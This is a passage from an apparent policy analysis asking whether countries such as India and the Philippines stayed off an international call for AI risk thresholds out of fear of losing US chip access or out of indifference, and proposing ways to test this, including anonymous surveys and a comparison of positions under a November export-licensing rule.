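It is hard to tell from outside whether a government that didn't sign was afraid to speak or didn't care. India and the Philippines both backed the 2024 plan for thresholds in Seoul, joined Pax Silica in early 2026, and were missing from the call's launch list in September. The Philippines had by then committed a 4,000-acre industrial zone to the American initiative. But five other developing countries that backed the plan didn't sign at launch either, and none of them was among the named members of Pax Silica, so the absences don't show that India and the Philippines traded away their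 concern about risk. A missed invitation may explain the absences as well as fear does.

The most helpful evidence would be private, such as negotiating instructions, records of threats or promises, and interviews with retired officials. It could show that a minister wanted a threshold and dropped it to protect a chip order. Researchers could also ask officials the same questions with and without a promise of anonymity. If many more supported a halt to dangerous training when nobody could identify their country, fear would be a better explanation than indifference.

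The November rule also allows a comparison over time. Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand now need licences that they didn't need in October, and their governments had already spoken publicly about AI. If they take noticeably milder positions at the UN's second Global Dialogue in May 2027 while similar countries outside the rule do not, that would be the first good evidence that dependence leads states to ask for looser thresholds. The evidence would be stronger if the governments that got their licences first also said the least.
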